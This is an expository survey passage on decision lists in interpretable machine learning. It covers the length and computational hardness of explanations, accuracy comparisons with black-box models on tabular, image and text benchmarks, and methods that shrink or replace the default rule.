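The function from Rivest's time that joins separate pairs of conditions shows how long an explanation can become. With n pairs, the list is

(x₁ ∧ x₂, 1), (x₃ ∧ x₄, 1), …, (x₂ₙ₋₁ ∧ x₂ₙ, 1), (true, 0)

Explaining a prediction of 1 takes only two facts, the two conditions of the rule that fired. The earlier rules don't matter because they also predict 1. Explaining a prediction of 0 takes n facts, one 0 from each pair, just as each rule for class 0 needed one condition per pair in the rule set without a default.

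With ten pairs, the explanation for a default prediction therefore contains ten facts, although the default has no conditions and no other rule has more than two. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) notes that explanations for decision lists may grow in proportion to the number of features. In this example, the explanation includes half of the features.

A prediction made by a rule near the end of the list can need a longer explanation than one made by the default. If the classes alternate down the list, the explanation may have to exclude many earlier rules, and the rule's own conditions add to the length. But when the default predicts one class after a series of rules for the other, its explanation has to exclude every one of those rules.

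Rules can share features, which shortens the explanation. Otero and Freitas give a list for diagnosing skin diseases in which the seventh rule predicts class 2 for one patient. The first seven rules contain ten conditions. The six earlier rules predict other classes, but two of them concern the same feature, so the patient's value for that feature excludes both. Five facts are therefore enough to exclude all six. The seventh rule adds three conditions, so eight facts guarantee the prediction.

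### Finding an explanation by hand

*No silver bullet* describes a procedure that anyone can follow with the list in front of them:

1. Write down the features in the rule that fired. If it was the default, there are none.
2. Go through the earlier rules that predict another class. For each one, add the feature in its first condition that fails.

The result always guarantees the prediction, because the rule that fired still fires unless an earlier rule for the same class does. It may contain more facts than necessary, however. Suppose a lender uses this list:

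- missed payment: refuse
- high income and owns a home: grant
- high income: grant
- default: refuse

An applicant with no missed payment, a high income and a home gets a loan under the second rule. The procedure gives all three facts, but the home makes no difference, because the third rule would have granted the loan even without the home. The reader has to look at the rules after the one that fired to notice this.

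The redundancy can also come from the way a program generates the rules. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva copied the paths of a decision tree for "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" into a list of seven rules and a default. One of these rules requires x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ and x₄, so the procedure gives four facts, although x₃ and x₄ are enough by themselves.

Explaining one prediction from a decision tree can also take a lot of reading, which weakens the argument that trees are preferable because a reader only has to follow one path. *No silver bullet* describes a tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which one path has 19 tests, at least 10 of them redundant.

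### Why short explanations are hard to find

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an abductive explanation for every decision list unless P = NP. One way to show this is to start from the problem of deciding whether a list can ever predict a given class, which is known to be NP-complete.

Deciding whether a list with the classes 0 and 1 can ever predict 1 is NP-complete, and a fast way of finding abductive explanations would also solve this problem quickly. We could classify any input, and if the list returned 1, the answer would be yes. If it returned 0, we would find an abductive explanation for that prediction. If the explanation contained no facts, the list would predict 0 for every input. If it contained any, some other input would get a 1.

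A tree's predictions are easier to explain than a list's. To test whether a few facts guarantee a tree's prediction, a program can check that the path to each leaf for another class contradicts at least one of the facts. Checking each rule of a list separately doesn't work, because a rule may be compatible with the facts but never fire on an input that fits them, if earlier rules always fire first.

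Contrastive explanations are also hard to compute. *No silver bullet* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some change to the input can alter a list's prediction.

These are worst-case results, and solvers usually do much better. A simple way to find one abductive explanation is to start with all the input's feature values and try dropping each in turn. After each deletion, a SAT solver looks for an input that has all the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds one, the program puts the dropped value back. An input with 20 features requires at most 20 searches.

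*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* reports a test on 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules, which CN2 learned from 72 datasets. On a laptop, the paper's program found every abductive explanation for every example within the limit of 30 minutes per list. Most examples had only one abductive explanation, and the average length of these explanations ranged from 1 feature on some datasets to 15.8 on others. Contrastive explanations were shorter, averaging at most 2.8 features on any dataset.

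Marques-Silva and Ignatiev later used the same data to test explanations found by hand. On the worst dataset for CN2, about half the facts in an average explanation were redundant, compared with about 60% for trees from a commercial program. The results varied widely, even within a dataset. In many datasets, some examples had explanations with no redundant facts, while in other cases a reader could drop 80% or more of the facts.

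Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible only if a person can find explanations by hand that are both correct and free of redundant facts, and they conclude that neither lists nor trees meet this standard. The standard is demanding, because an explanation with a redundant fact is still correct, and a doctor checking a diagnosis may not mind reading the extra fact. Redundancy matters more in the lending example, where the applicant might wrongly conclude that owning a home helped.

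### When a rule explains itself

Reading the rule that fired would be enough to explain a prediction if the rule's conditions always guaranteed that prediction. Siala and colleagues worked out when they do for unordered rules whose conditions have the form "feature = value". A rule's conditions guarantee its prediction if no rule for another class can fire on the same input. If no two rules in the set for different classes can fire on the same input (no negative overlap), and the rule has no redundant conditions, its conditions are also an abductive explanation.

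A condition is redundant if the rule's other conditions already imply it. For example, if only adults have salaries, a rule that requires a salary doesn't also need to require an age over 10. A condition is also redundant if other rules for the same class cover every extra input the rule would match without it, as with the home condition in the lending example.

The audit excluded decision lists because they are so hard to explain. But the result also shows that a list is easy to explain when rules for different classes never overlap. The order of the rules then makes no difference to the prediction, and each rule above the default can serve as its own explanation. The default still can't, because it applies only when no other rule does.

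The audit found that learning programs rarely produce such rules. It covered 127 rule sets from Orange, averaging 175 rules each, though the analysis of 12 sets ran out of time. On average, 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. In rule sets from Boomer, which combines many rules to improve accuracy, the figure was 99%.

These are percentages of rule pairs, so they don't mean that half of Orange's predictions involved a conflict. The inputs on which two rules overlap may be rare.

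High figures are unsurprising when rules are short. Two rules usually avoid overlap by requiring different values of the same feature, such as high income in one and ordinary income in the other. A rule about missed payments and a rule about income have no feature in common, so they overlap unless the two conditions never occur together. Adding conditions would separate the rules but make them longer.

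The paths in a decision tree don't overlap, but the audit still found many redundant conditions in them. It tested 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and ran out of time on 21. Each of the other 175 had at least one condition that was redundant because other paths led to the same class. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant. For trees from a program that searches for the best whole tree, the share was about 10% among trees that had any redundant conditions.

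### Short explanations for both classes

Cooper and colleagues looked for models that always have short explanations. They call a family of models interpretable if, for some fixed number k, every prediction has an abductive explanation of at most k features.

For two classes and features that are either true or false, this is possible exactly when both classes can be written as k-DNF formulas, which join terms of at most k literals with "or". A term that is true of the input then explains the prediction, for either class. The function "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" qualifies with k = 2, because class 0 can be written with the four two-condition rules listed in the section on Rivest. The same kind of function with ten pairs qualifies only if k is at least 10.

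Trees that ask at most k questions also qualify, since the path to a leaf is an explanation. Cooper and colleagues propose another family, which they call nested k-DNFs. To build one, a program arranges conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each rule takes conditions from the start of one or more rows, without skipping any, and has at most k conditions in total. For k = 2, a lender might use this grid:

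| Row | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | missed payment | under a year in the job |
| B | large debts | no savings |

The lender could then refuse applicants who meet any of these rules:

- missed payment and under a year in the job
- large debts and no savings
- missed payment and large debts

Everyone else gets a loan. The grid doesn't allow the rule "under a year in the job and large debts", because that rule would skip the first condition in row A.

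A refusal can be explained by at most two facts, the conditions of one rule. An approved loan can be explained by the first condition that fails in each rule. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment but has been in the same job for ten years and has no large debts. The job and the lack of large debts together make all three rules fail.

This always works because a rule that contains one condition in a row must also contain every earlier condition in that row. A rule that fails on any condition in a row therefore contains the first one that fails, so k facts, one for each row, are enough to exclude every rule.

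A nested k-DNF written as a decision list has rules for one class and a default for the other. Each of the default's predictions can be explained with at most k facts, however many rules come before it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that a model with explanations this short never needs more than kᵏ rules for a class, which is 4 rules when k is 2 and 27 when k is 3.

Nested k-DNFs were compared with CART trees of depth k on 11 datasets, with k from 2 to 6. At k = 4, formulas for one class were more accurate than the trees on four datasets and less accurate on seven. Formulas for the other class were more accurate on five, less accurate on four and tied on two. The choice of class could make a large difference. On car evaluation data, the two sets of formulas were 83% and 92% accurate, and the tree was 92% accurate.

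The formulas usually had less than half as many rules as the trees had leaves. This comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because a tree has leaves for both classes, while a nested k-DNF describes only one. Trees did much better on some problems when they were allowed more tests. On banknote data with k = 6, the tree scored 99%, while the formulas scored 90% and 89%. Cooper and colleagues used a simple greedy method to build the formulas and expect better search methods to improve them.

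### How long a list can be

The hardness results have little bearing on very short lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva excluded lists produced by programs such as CORELS from their tests because these had only "a couple of rules and a few literals in total". Such short lists appeal to people who want to follow a list by hand.

The procedure for finding explanations by hand gives a simple limit. Suppose a list has m rules above the default, each with at most c conditions. The last of these rules needs at most c facts of its own and one for each of the m − 1 rules before it. A default prediction needs at most m facts. No explanation is therefore longer than

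m + c − 1 facts.

Adding a rule, or allowing each rule one more condition, can lengthen the longest explanation by one fact. Explaining a prediction takes at most four facts in a list of three rules with up to two conditions each, but may take 22 in a list of 20 rules with up to three conditions each.

Features that appear in several rules often reduce the number of facts needed to explain a prediction. In the reoffending list from the first section, age and record are enough to guarantee a "no" for a man of 40 with no prior offences. Explaining the prediction for a woman of 19 with two prior offences takes three facts, because her sex excludes the first rule, her age the second and her record the third. No explanation needs more than three facts, since the list uses only three features.

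Lists that predict probabilities allow fewer shortcuts, because each rule usually gives a different probability, so an explanation has to exclude every earlier rule. Explaining the default in the stroke list takes six facts: the patient's age and the absence of five conditions. A doctor could easily check these against the patient's record.

*No silver bullet* suggests that even an explanation without redundant facts could be too long to grasp, and cites George Miller's 1956 paper on memory, known for its estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. If a list has six rules with up to two conditions each, explaining a prediction takes at most seven facts. About half a dozen short rules is therefore a reasonable target for people who have to explain individual decisions without software. It isn't a firm limit, since a person with the list on paper doesn't have to remember it, and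 the experiments with people don't establish a cutoff.

A longer list may still be useful if a solver finds the explanations. *No silver bullet* reports that checking an explanation for redundant facts took a small fraction of a second. But an applicant or loan officer would then depend on a program to explain each decision, as they would with a black-box model.

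## 2018 to 2026: Accuracy compared with black-box models

A short decision list is easy to check, but a lender will also want to know how many more mistakes it makes than a black-box model would. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer depends on the data and on whether one rule or many decide each case.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. Rudin writes that once such data has been preprocessed, complex classifiers such as neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or decision lists. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before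 it.

Readable models can also help people improve their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding problems in the data and processing it again.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add a second model that explains it. Rudin objects that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

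An explanation that reproduces a model's predictions can still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in these data. This objection applies to approximate explanations but not to abductive explanations, which are exact by definition.

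Rudin suggests that organisations selling black-box models for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The opposing argument is that decision lists may be less accurate than black-box models on the many problems where individual features mean little, such as the pixels of an image or most words in a text. Even in a table, the evidence may be spread over many weak features, or the outcome may change gradually instead of at a threshold.

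### The recidivism list

Rudin's best-known example is the reoffending list from the first section, which CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The default, "no arrest", applies to people aged 24 or over with at most three prior offences, people aged 21 to 23 with at most one, and women aged 18 to 20 with at most three.

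Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data, with similar rates of true and false positives. The list needs three facts about a person, while COMPAS needs more than 130. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 73% on a form with 130 answers and 3% on a form with three.

However, this comparison provides little evidence about powerful black boxes, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it around a questionnaire, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites research in which standard machine-learning methods predicted recidivism about as well as interpretable ones, which is better evidence for the general claim. That similarity could still mean that the available facts predict arrests poorly, so no method can do much better than a few rules.

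CORELS also had the advantage of being trained on Broward County's own records, whereas courts across the US use COMPAS. COMPAS gives a risk score, so comparing it with a list that outputs "yes" or "no" requires a cut-off. A judge who wants to rank defendants by risk would get less information from the list.

The data for both models record arrests, so they miss crimes that the police never solved and include arrests of innocent people. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a model may look accurate partly because it predicts where they make arrests. A readable list makes this problem easier to discuss but doesn't correct it.

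### Benchmarks on tabular data

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared rule learners with black-box models on two collections of tabular datasets. The first contains the 42 datasets from their comparison of decision-list programs, scored by macro-F1. The second is TabArena, which includes 30 two-class tasks. For these tasks they report AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

| Model | Macro-F1, 42 datasets | AUC, 30 tasks |
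|---|---|---|
| Single lists (five programs) | 65.8–68.6 | 0.613–0.739 |
| Single tree (CART) | 73.5 | 0.668 |
| Logistic regression | 73.7 | 0.817 |
| Weighted rules (RuleFit) | 74.4 | 0.817 |
| Weighted rules (FLARE, small version) | 74.0 | 0.794 |
| Weighted rules (FLARE, full version) | 77.7 | 0.825 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 77.9 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| Boosted trees (three programs) | 78.7–78.8 | 0.841–0.850 |

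The best single list is 10 points behind boosted trees on the first collection, while the full version of FLARE is 1 point behind. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature and for some pairs of features, is the readable model closest to boosted trees overall. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that no explainable method matches the best boosted trees, but on TabArena as a whole, EBM had a better average rank than two of the three boosted-tree programs. These results support Rudin's claim much better for interpretable models in general than for decision lists.

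The lists also score about 5 to 8 points lower than a single tree in macro-F1, even though every tree has an equivalent list. This is partly because CART could grow trees up to 32 questions deep, while CLASSY could use at most 40 rules and NeuRules at most 30. Macro-F1 also emphasizes rare classes. The researchers' tuning could give these classes extra weight in CART, logistic regression and the boosted trees, but their tuning of the list programs did not include this option.

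The gap appears smaller for at least one program when measured by plain accuracy. In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), the same researchers compared another of their methods with several rivals on 30 datasets. Their figures imply that logistic regression was on average about 2 percentage points more accurate than NeuRules and 6 points more accurate than RL-Net, while CART was half a point more accurate than NeuRules. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) found no evidence of a difference between lists and trees that pass the same share of inputs to a black box.

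The AUC column also puts lists at a disadvantage, because the researchers had only a predicted class from RIPPER, CLASSY and CORELS, so all cases with the same prediction tied. For example, the loan list's AUC for identifying applicants who should be refused is 0.81 if the list outputs only "refuse" or "grant" and 0.84 if each rule outputs its own percentage. But ties can't explain the whole gap, since NeuRules gives probabilities and its AUC of 0.739 is still well below that of logistic regression.

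A large set of rules can be more accurate than some black-box models. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* compares the rule learner LORD with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by a boundary with a wide margin. With both tuned, LORD averaged 93.4% accuracy on 23 datasets and the support vector machine averaged 87.7%. LORD did better on the large datasets, but the support vector machine did better on most of the small ones. LORD's rule sets are much larger than those of earlier rule learners, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of short lists.

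Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable methods, none of them decision lists, on 79 two-class datasets. EBM did slightly better than the rest and a simple Bayesian classifier did poorly, but the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tried, with little success, to predict the best method from properties of a dataset such as its size and class balance. Someone who needs a readable model should therefore try several methods.

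Rudin would reply that such benchmarks keep the data fixed, so nobody can use what they learn from a readable model to improve the features. The criticism is fair, although better features may also help the black-box model.

### Foundation models and SR4-Fit

Tabular foundation models are a newer type of black-box model. They are neural networks trained in advance on many other datasets, often artificial ones, and they can make predictions for a new table without tuning. *OmniTabBench* (2026) ranks eight models, including the foundation model TabPFN, on 1,815 datasets. It compares boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models, so it doesn't measure how much less accurate a decision list would be. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez don't report a score for a foundation model.

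Foundation models may also help build readable classifiers. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) describes a way to extract rules from them. A program fits the model to a table, then gives it an input in which certain feature values are marked as present and all others are equally likely. If the model predicts another value with high confidence, the program records this as a rule. Interpretable classifiers can use these rules in place of conventionally mined ones.

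Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, report that a rule-based method outperformed black boxes in predicting which party would win each US House district. SR4-Fit adds up weighted rules and features, so this is not a useful test of decision lists. It is also an undemanding test of black boxes, because the study included only a random forest and a support vector machine, and every method was right about 99% of the time. The researchers also chose SR4-Fit's settings based on accuracy over repeated trials, which may have favoured it.

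### Why single lists lose accuracy

One cause is that a rule divides a numeric feature at a cut-point and ignores differences on either side. Suppose applicants deserve a loan exactly when their income exceeds their debts, and both amounts are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. A program that sorts both into bands of $10,000 can't tell which is larger when they fall in the same band. This happens for one applicant in ten, and any list gets half of these wrong, for an error rate of 5%. One list that does this well begins:

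- income over $90,000: grant
- debts over $90,000: refuse
- income over $80,000: grant
- debts over $80,000: refuse

It continues in this way for 18 rules and a default. Logistic regression can subtract debts from income and make no errors.

Finer cut-points would help in this example, but coarse cut-points are probably not the main problem in the benchmarks. NeuRules learns its own thresholds, yet it scored no better than CORELS, which had at most nine bands for each feature.

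A second cause is that only one rule decides each case. Suppose two classes are equally common, and 21 independent clues each point to the right class 60% of the time. Following the majority of the clues gives the right answer 83% of the time. A rule that requires four particular clues to indicate "yes" is right about 84% of the time but applies to only 8% of inputs. A list that reproduced the majority vote exactly would have to start with a rule of at least 11 conditions, because 11 is the smallest majority of 21 clues.

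Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested how much FLARE depends on adding up many contributions. Macro-F1 fell by about 1 point when they counted only the ten largest contributions to each decision, and by about 3 points when they counted only five. They also built 30 trees with completely random questions and used logistic regression to weight the leaves. This scored 72.2, more than any of the list programs, but the regression gave rare classes extra weight, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

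A third cause is that later rules are learned from fewer examples. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each rule captures a fifth of those that remain. The first rule captures 200 examples, the tenth captures 27 and the twentieth captures 3. If a rule's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 200 examples will usually be within 6 percentage points of that, but on 27 examples it could easily be 15 points off. Boosted trees avoid this because each new tree can be trained on all the examples.

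Comparing LORD with RIPPER gives some idea of how much the shortage of examples reduces accuracy. LORD looks for the best rule for each training example without removing any examples, then classifies each new case with the best matching rule. It therefore shares the second weakness of lists but not the third. On 22 datasets, LORD averaged 92.7% accuracy with its default setting and RIPPER averaged 91.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortage may lower RIPPER's accuracy by about a percentage point on average, though the two programs also differ in other ways.

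### Images and text

These weaknesses matter more for images and text. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used photographs of 200 bird species, which a black-box neural network had first described in terms of 112 concepts chosen by people. Logistic regression identified the species from these concepts with a macro-F1 of 43.6. NeuRules scored 23.0 and RL-Net 3.8, even though neither had to interpret the pixels itself. The 200 classes made the task especially hard for a list, because each rule predicts only one class.

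The text dataset was Cora, a network of papers that cite one another. The task was to sort the papers into seven subjects by their words and citations, with only 140 labelled papers for training. CLASSY classified 48% of the test papers correctly and RIPPER 49%, while two neural networks designed for such data reached 82% and 83%. A short rule can use only a few words, and most papers contain few of the words in the vocabulary.

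### Lists written by language models

Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, describes Narrative Learning, in which language models write a classifier in plain words:

1. An "overseer" model writes instructions for classifying a case.
2. A cheaper "underling" model applies the instructions to each case separately.
3. The overseer receives the accuracy and related scores, along with a few training examples that the underling got right and a few that it got wrong, and writes new instructions.
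4. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on separate validation data.

Three sets of instructions, usually from different overseers, then vote on each case.

The instructions can take any form, but OpenAI's o1 model wrote a decision list for predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*:

- four or more siblings or spouses on board: died
- male, boarded at Southampton and older than about three: died
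- female, boarded at Queenstown and paid a fare below 7.7: died
- otherwise: survived

The default predicts that most men who boarded at the other two ports survived, which nobody familiar with the disaster would expect. But o1 didn't know the data were about the *Titanic*, because Baker had disguised them as the results of a medical treatment to prevent the models from using what they already knew.

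Baker tested Narrative Learning on six two-class datasets with 200 to 1,000 examples each, and reports that it became more accurate than the other explainable models on five of them. On the *Titanic* data, for example, the reported accuracies are 78% for Narrative Learning, 77% for EBM, 71% for CORELS and 33% for Bayesian Rule Lists.

These figures can't be ordinary accuracies. A baseline that always predicts the most common class scores below 50% on five of the six datasets, but with two classes it should normally be right at least half the time. Baker also writes that Narrative Learning classified every test example correctly on one dataset, but the table gives 75% for that dataset. The study therefore shows that language models can write readable lists, but not how the accuracy of those lists compares with that of CORELS. It includes no boosted trees or other black-box models.

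Narrative Learning is also harder to check than a single list, because a reader has to follow three sets of instructions and trust the underling to apply them correctly. One model that Baker tried as an underling couldn't apply them correctly. The experiments ran from February to July 2025, and current language models would probably do better at both tasks.

### Costs other than accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk turn out to be bad risks. The default rule in the loan list gives a 20% risk to all 40 applicants who reach it. This is right on average for the training data, but the list can't separate the safer applicants among them from the riskier ones.

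Log-loss measures the quality of such probabilities as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so it severely penalises confident mistakes. On the eight TabArena tasks with more than two classes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez report a log-loss of 0.27 to 0.28 for boosted trees, 0.46 for NeuRules and 1.77 for RL-Net. RL-Net therefore did worse than giving every class the same probability, which would score about 1.29.

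Small changes in the training data can also produce a different set of rules. Murali Krishnan and Hougen measured this with the Dice–Sørensen index, which is 1 if two runs find exactly the same rules and 0 if they have none in common. On four versions of the election data, SR4-Fit scored between 0.48 and 0.85, while the random forest scored at most 0.06. Decision lists may be less stable than weighted rules, because a change to an early rule also changes which examples are left for learning the later ones.

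Lists can also take longer to train than boosted trees. On a typical dataset in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's tests, the boosted-tree program XGBoost took 0.2 seconds, CORELS 1.4, RIPPER 2.2, CLASSY 17, NeuRules 35 and RL-Net 334. These times are a rough guide, because some programs used a graphics processor and the researchers limited the length of CORELS's search. Billa and colleagues found that a program that searches for the best sparse tree took about 100 times as long as a greedy one and produced trees that were smaller but no more accurate. These delays would matter little to a lender that retrains its model once a month.

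Decision lists have a clear advantage when people need to add information or correct mistakes. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but many may not know this. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it uses only age, sex and prior offences.

A list is also easier to repair. If the lender discovers that R3 was based on faulty records, it can delete the rule, and only the 10 applicants R3 captured could get a different decision. Removing one tree from a boosted model could change the score of every applicant.

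## 2019 to 2026: Shrinking or replacing the default rule

A decision list classifies every input, but when most inputs reach the default rule, most predictions come without a reason. To address this, some methods learn rules that cover more inputs, so that fewer reach the default. Others remove the default and either pass unmatched inputs to a person or classify them with a black-box model.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

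Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, tested rule learners on twelve datasets and reported the rule share alongside accuracy. These are the results for the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year:

| Program | Accuracy | Rule share |
|---|---|---|
| IDS | 81% | 6% |
| RIPPER | 81% | 33% |
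| DefragTrees | 81% | 87% |
| GRA | 82% | 90% |

IDS learned the rule sets in Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's experiment with readers. DefragTrees simplifies an ensemble of trees, and GRA is one of Antony and colleagues' own algorithms. The four methods have similar accuracy, but IDS leaves 94% of people to the default. Its overall accuracy is 81%, so even if its rules never made a mistake, the default would have to be right about 80% of the time. Nearly all of its correct predictions therefore come without a stated reason.

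RIPPER's rule share is low partly by design, because it learns no rules for the most common class. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, RIPPER and IDS both had a rule share of 10% and an accuracy of 89%. About 89% of the customers in that dataset declined the bank's offer, so a default rule predicting "no" would have been about as accurate by itself.

A high rule share can also mislead. A lender could raise it to 100% by adding the rule "if the applicant is an adult, grant the loan", but this rule would act as a default because every applicant is an adult. The rule share is informative only if the rules are also more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

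### Learning rules that cover more

Antony and colleagues' method, CDPR, learns an unordered rule set in three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of decision trees and turn each path from a root to a leaf into a candidate rule.
2. Keep the candidates that have at most δ conditions and are right on at least a share α of the training examples they cover.
3. Choose at most γ of these rules so that together they cover as many examples as possible. No chosen rule may share more than a fraction β of its examples with another.

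The number of examples that a set of rules covers is a submodular function, which means that it has diminishing returns. If f is the number covered, C is part of a larger set D, and e is a rule in neither, then

f(C ∪ {e}) − f(C) ≥ f(D ∪ {e}) − f(D).

In the loan data, the rule for new jobs covers 16 applicants, but it adds only 10 new applicants when the set already contains the rule for missed payments. Greedy methods work well on functions with diminishing gains like this. With no limit on overlap, repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most new examples always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

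GRA, the main algorithm for step 3, takes the candidate with the largest coverage, discards every other candidate that overlaps with it too much, and repeats. Suppose α is 80%, β is 40%, and the lender has these candidates:

| Candidate | Applicants covered | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment and at least a year in the job: grant | 70 | 59 |
| High income: grant | 35 | 28 |
| Missed payment: refuse | 20 | 18 |
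| Under a year in the job: refuse | 16 | 13 |

GRA takes the first rule and discards the second, because the first already covers 30 of the second rule's 35 applicants. It then adds both refusal rules. The three rules cover all 100 applicants and make the same decisions as the original list, so the rule share rises from 60% to 100% with no loss of accuracy. Applicants who used to get a loan by default now get one because they have no missed payment and have been in their job for at least a year. The new rule's two conditions are the same as the abductive explanation of the default's decision.

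Replacing a default doesn't always take so few rules. It would take 1,024 in the earlier example with ten pairs of conditions, while Antony and colleagues allow at most 12.

They also state a guarantee for GRA. If S is the set it finds and S* is the best set allowed, then

f(S) ≥ [1 − (1 − (1 − β)/(γ(1 + dβ)))^γ] × f(S*).

For each chosen rule, count the candidates that overlap too much with it; d is the smallest of these counts. However, the guarantee can fail because the proof doesn't account for early choices that eliminate rules needed later. Suppose β is 10%, γ is 5, and one candidate covers 100 examples. Five others cover 90 each, sharing 10 with the first candidate and none with each other. GRA takes the largest rule, discards the other five because 10 out of 90 is more than 10%, and stops with 100 examples covered. The five discarded rules would have covered 450. With d equal to 5,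 the formula gives a minimum of 47% of that, or 212 examples.

A faster algorithm, GDY, replaces the limit on overlap with a penalty. It maximises

coverage + λ × (N − average overlap),

where N is the number of examples, and its stated guarantee is a quarter of the best possible score. This says almost nothing about coverage. Antony and colleagues set λ to at least 1, and any single rule then earns at least half of the best possible score, however few examples it covers.

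The case for CDPR therefore rests on its test results, averaged here over the twelve datasets:

| Program | Accuracy | Rule share | Conditions in the longest rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRA | 85% | 97% | 4 | 7 |
| GDY | 84% | 91% | 4 | 7 |
| IDS | 82% | 35% | 4 | 8 |
| DefragTrees | 76% | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| RIPPER | 80% | 31% | 5 | 7 |

Antony and colleagues describe this as a more than 2.5-fold improvement in coverage, but they are comparing CDPR with IDS. DefragTrees already covered 90% of inputs, so CDPR's achievement is to match that coverage with short, accurate rules. The user must still decide which class the default predicts and what happens when rules clash. Clashes can be frequent, because the tests allowed a rule to share 40% or more of its examples with another.

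### Leaving some inputs undecided

Without its default rule, a list is no longer exhaustive, so someone else has to decide the inputs that match no rule. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models that can abstain when they are likely to be wrong, so that a human expert can take over. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes the aim as balancing accuracy on the accepted inputs against the number rejected.

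Without its default, the loan list decides 60 applications with 87% accuracy and passes the other 40 to a loan officer. The officer improves on the default only by getting at least 33 of those 40 right. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) points out that experts may be wrong too.

Removing the default is a poor way to choose which cases a person reviews. R3 is the least reliable part of the loan list, as it is right on only 7 of its 10 applicants. If the lender keeps the default and changes R3's prediction to "refer to an officer", the list decides 90 applications and gets 77 (86%) right. That is almost as accurate as the list without a default, and the officer reviews 10 cases instead of 40.

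The absence of a matching rule also does not show that an applicant is unusual. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* distinguishes methods that abstain on inputs far from the training data from methods that abstain near the boundary between classes. A list without a default does not reliably do either. For example, it would still reject an applicant with a missed payment whose circumstances were unlike anything in the records, because that applicant matches R1.

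### Putting a black box in the default's place

Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, kept the model exhaustive by letting a black box decide the unmatched inputs. The resulting hybrid rule set, or HyRS, checks its rules for the positive class first, then its rules for the negative class, and then asks the black box. The share of inputs that the rules decide is the model's transparency. HyRS takes a trained black box and looks for the rules that minimise

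(errors ÷ number of examples) + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × transparency.

The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. Sometimes it picks an example that the model gets wrong. If the black box made the error, the search adds a rule that classifies the example correctly. If a rule made the error, the search may delete that rule. Like the search in Bayesian Rule Lists, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the score worse.

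Suppose the lender has a black box that uses many more facts about each applicant and is right on 88 of the 100. It is right on 18 of R1's 20 applicants, 27 of R2's 30, 8 of R3's 10 and 35 of the default rule's 40. The debt rule from an earlier section captures 10 of those last 40 and is right on 6 of them, and the black box is right on 9 of the same 10.

| Model | Transparency | Right by rules | Right by black box | Total right |
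|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box only | 0% | – | 88 | 88 |
| R1, black box | 20% | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| R1, R2, black box | 50% | 45 | 43 | 88 |
| R1, R2, R3, black box | 60% | 52 | 35 | 87 |
| R1, R2, R3, debt rule, black box | 70% | 58 | 26 | 84 |
| R1, R2, R3, default | 100% | 84 | – | 84 |

Adding a rule at the end moves inputs from the black box to the rules, so the new rule's accuracy has to be compared with the black box's on those inputs. The debt rule gained two correct decisions in the ordinary list, but it loses three when the black box is the default. R2 prevented no errors in the ordinary list, but with the black box it gives 30 people a reason for their decisions without losing any correct ones.

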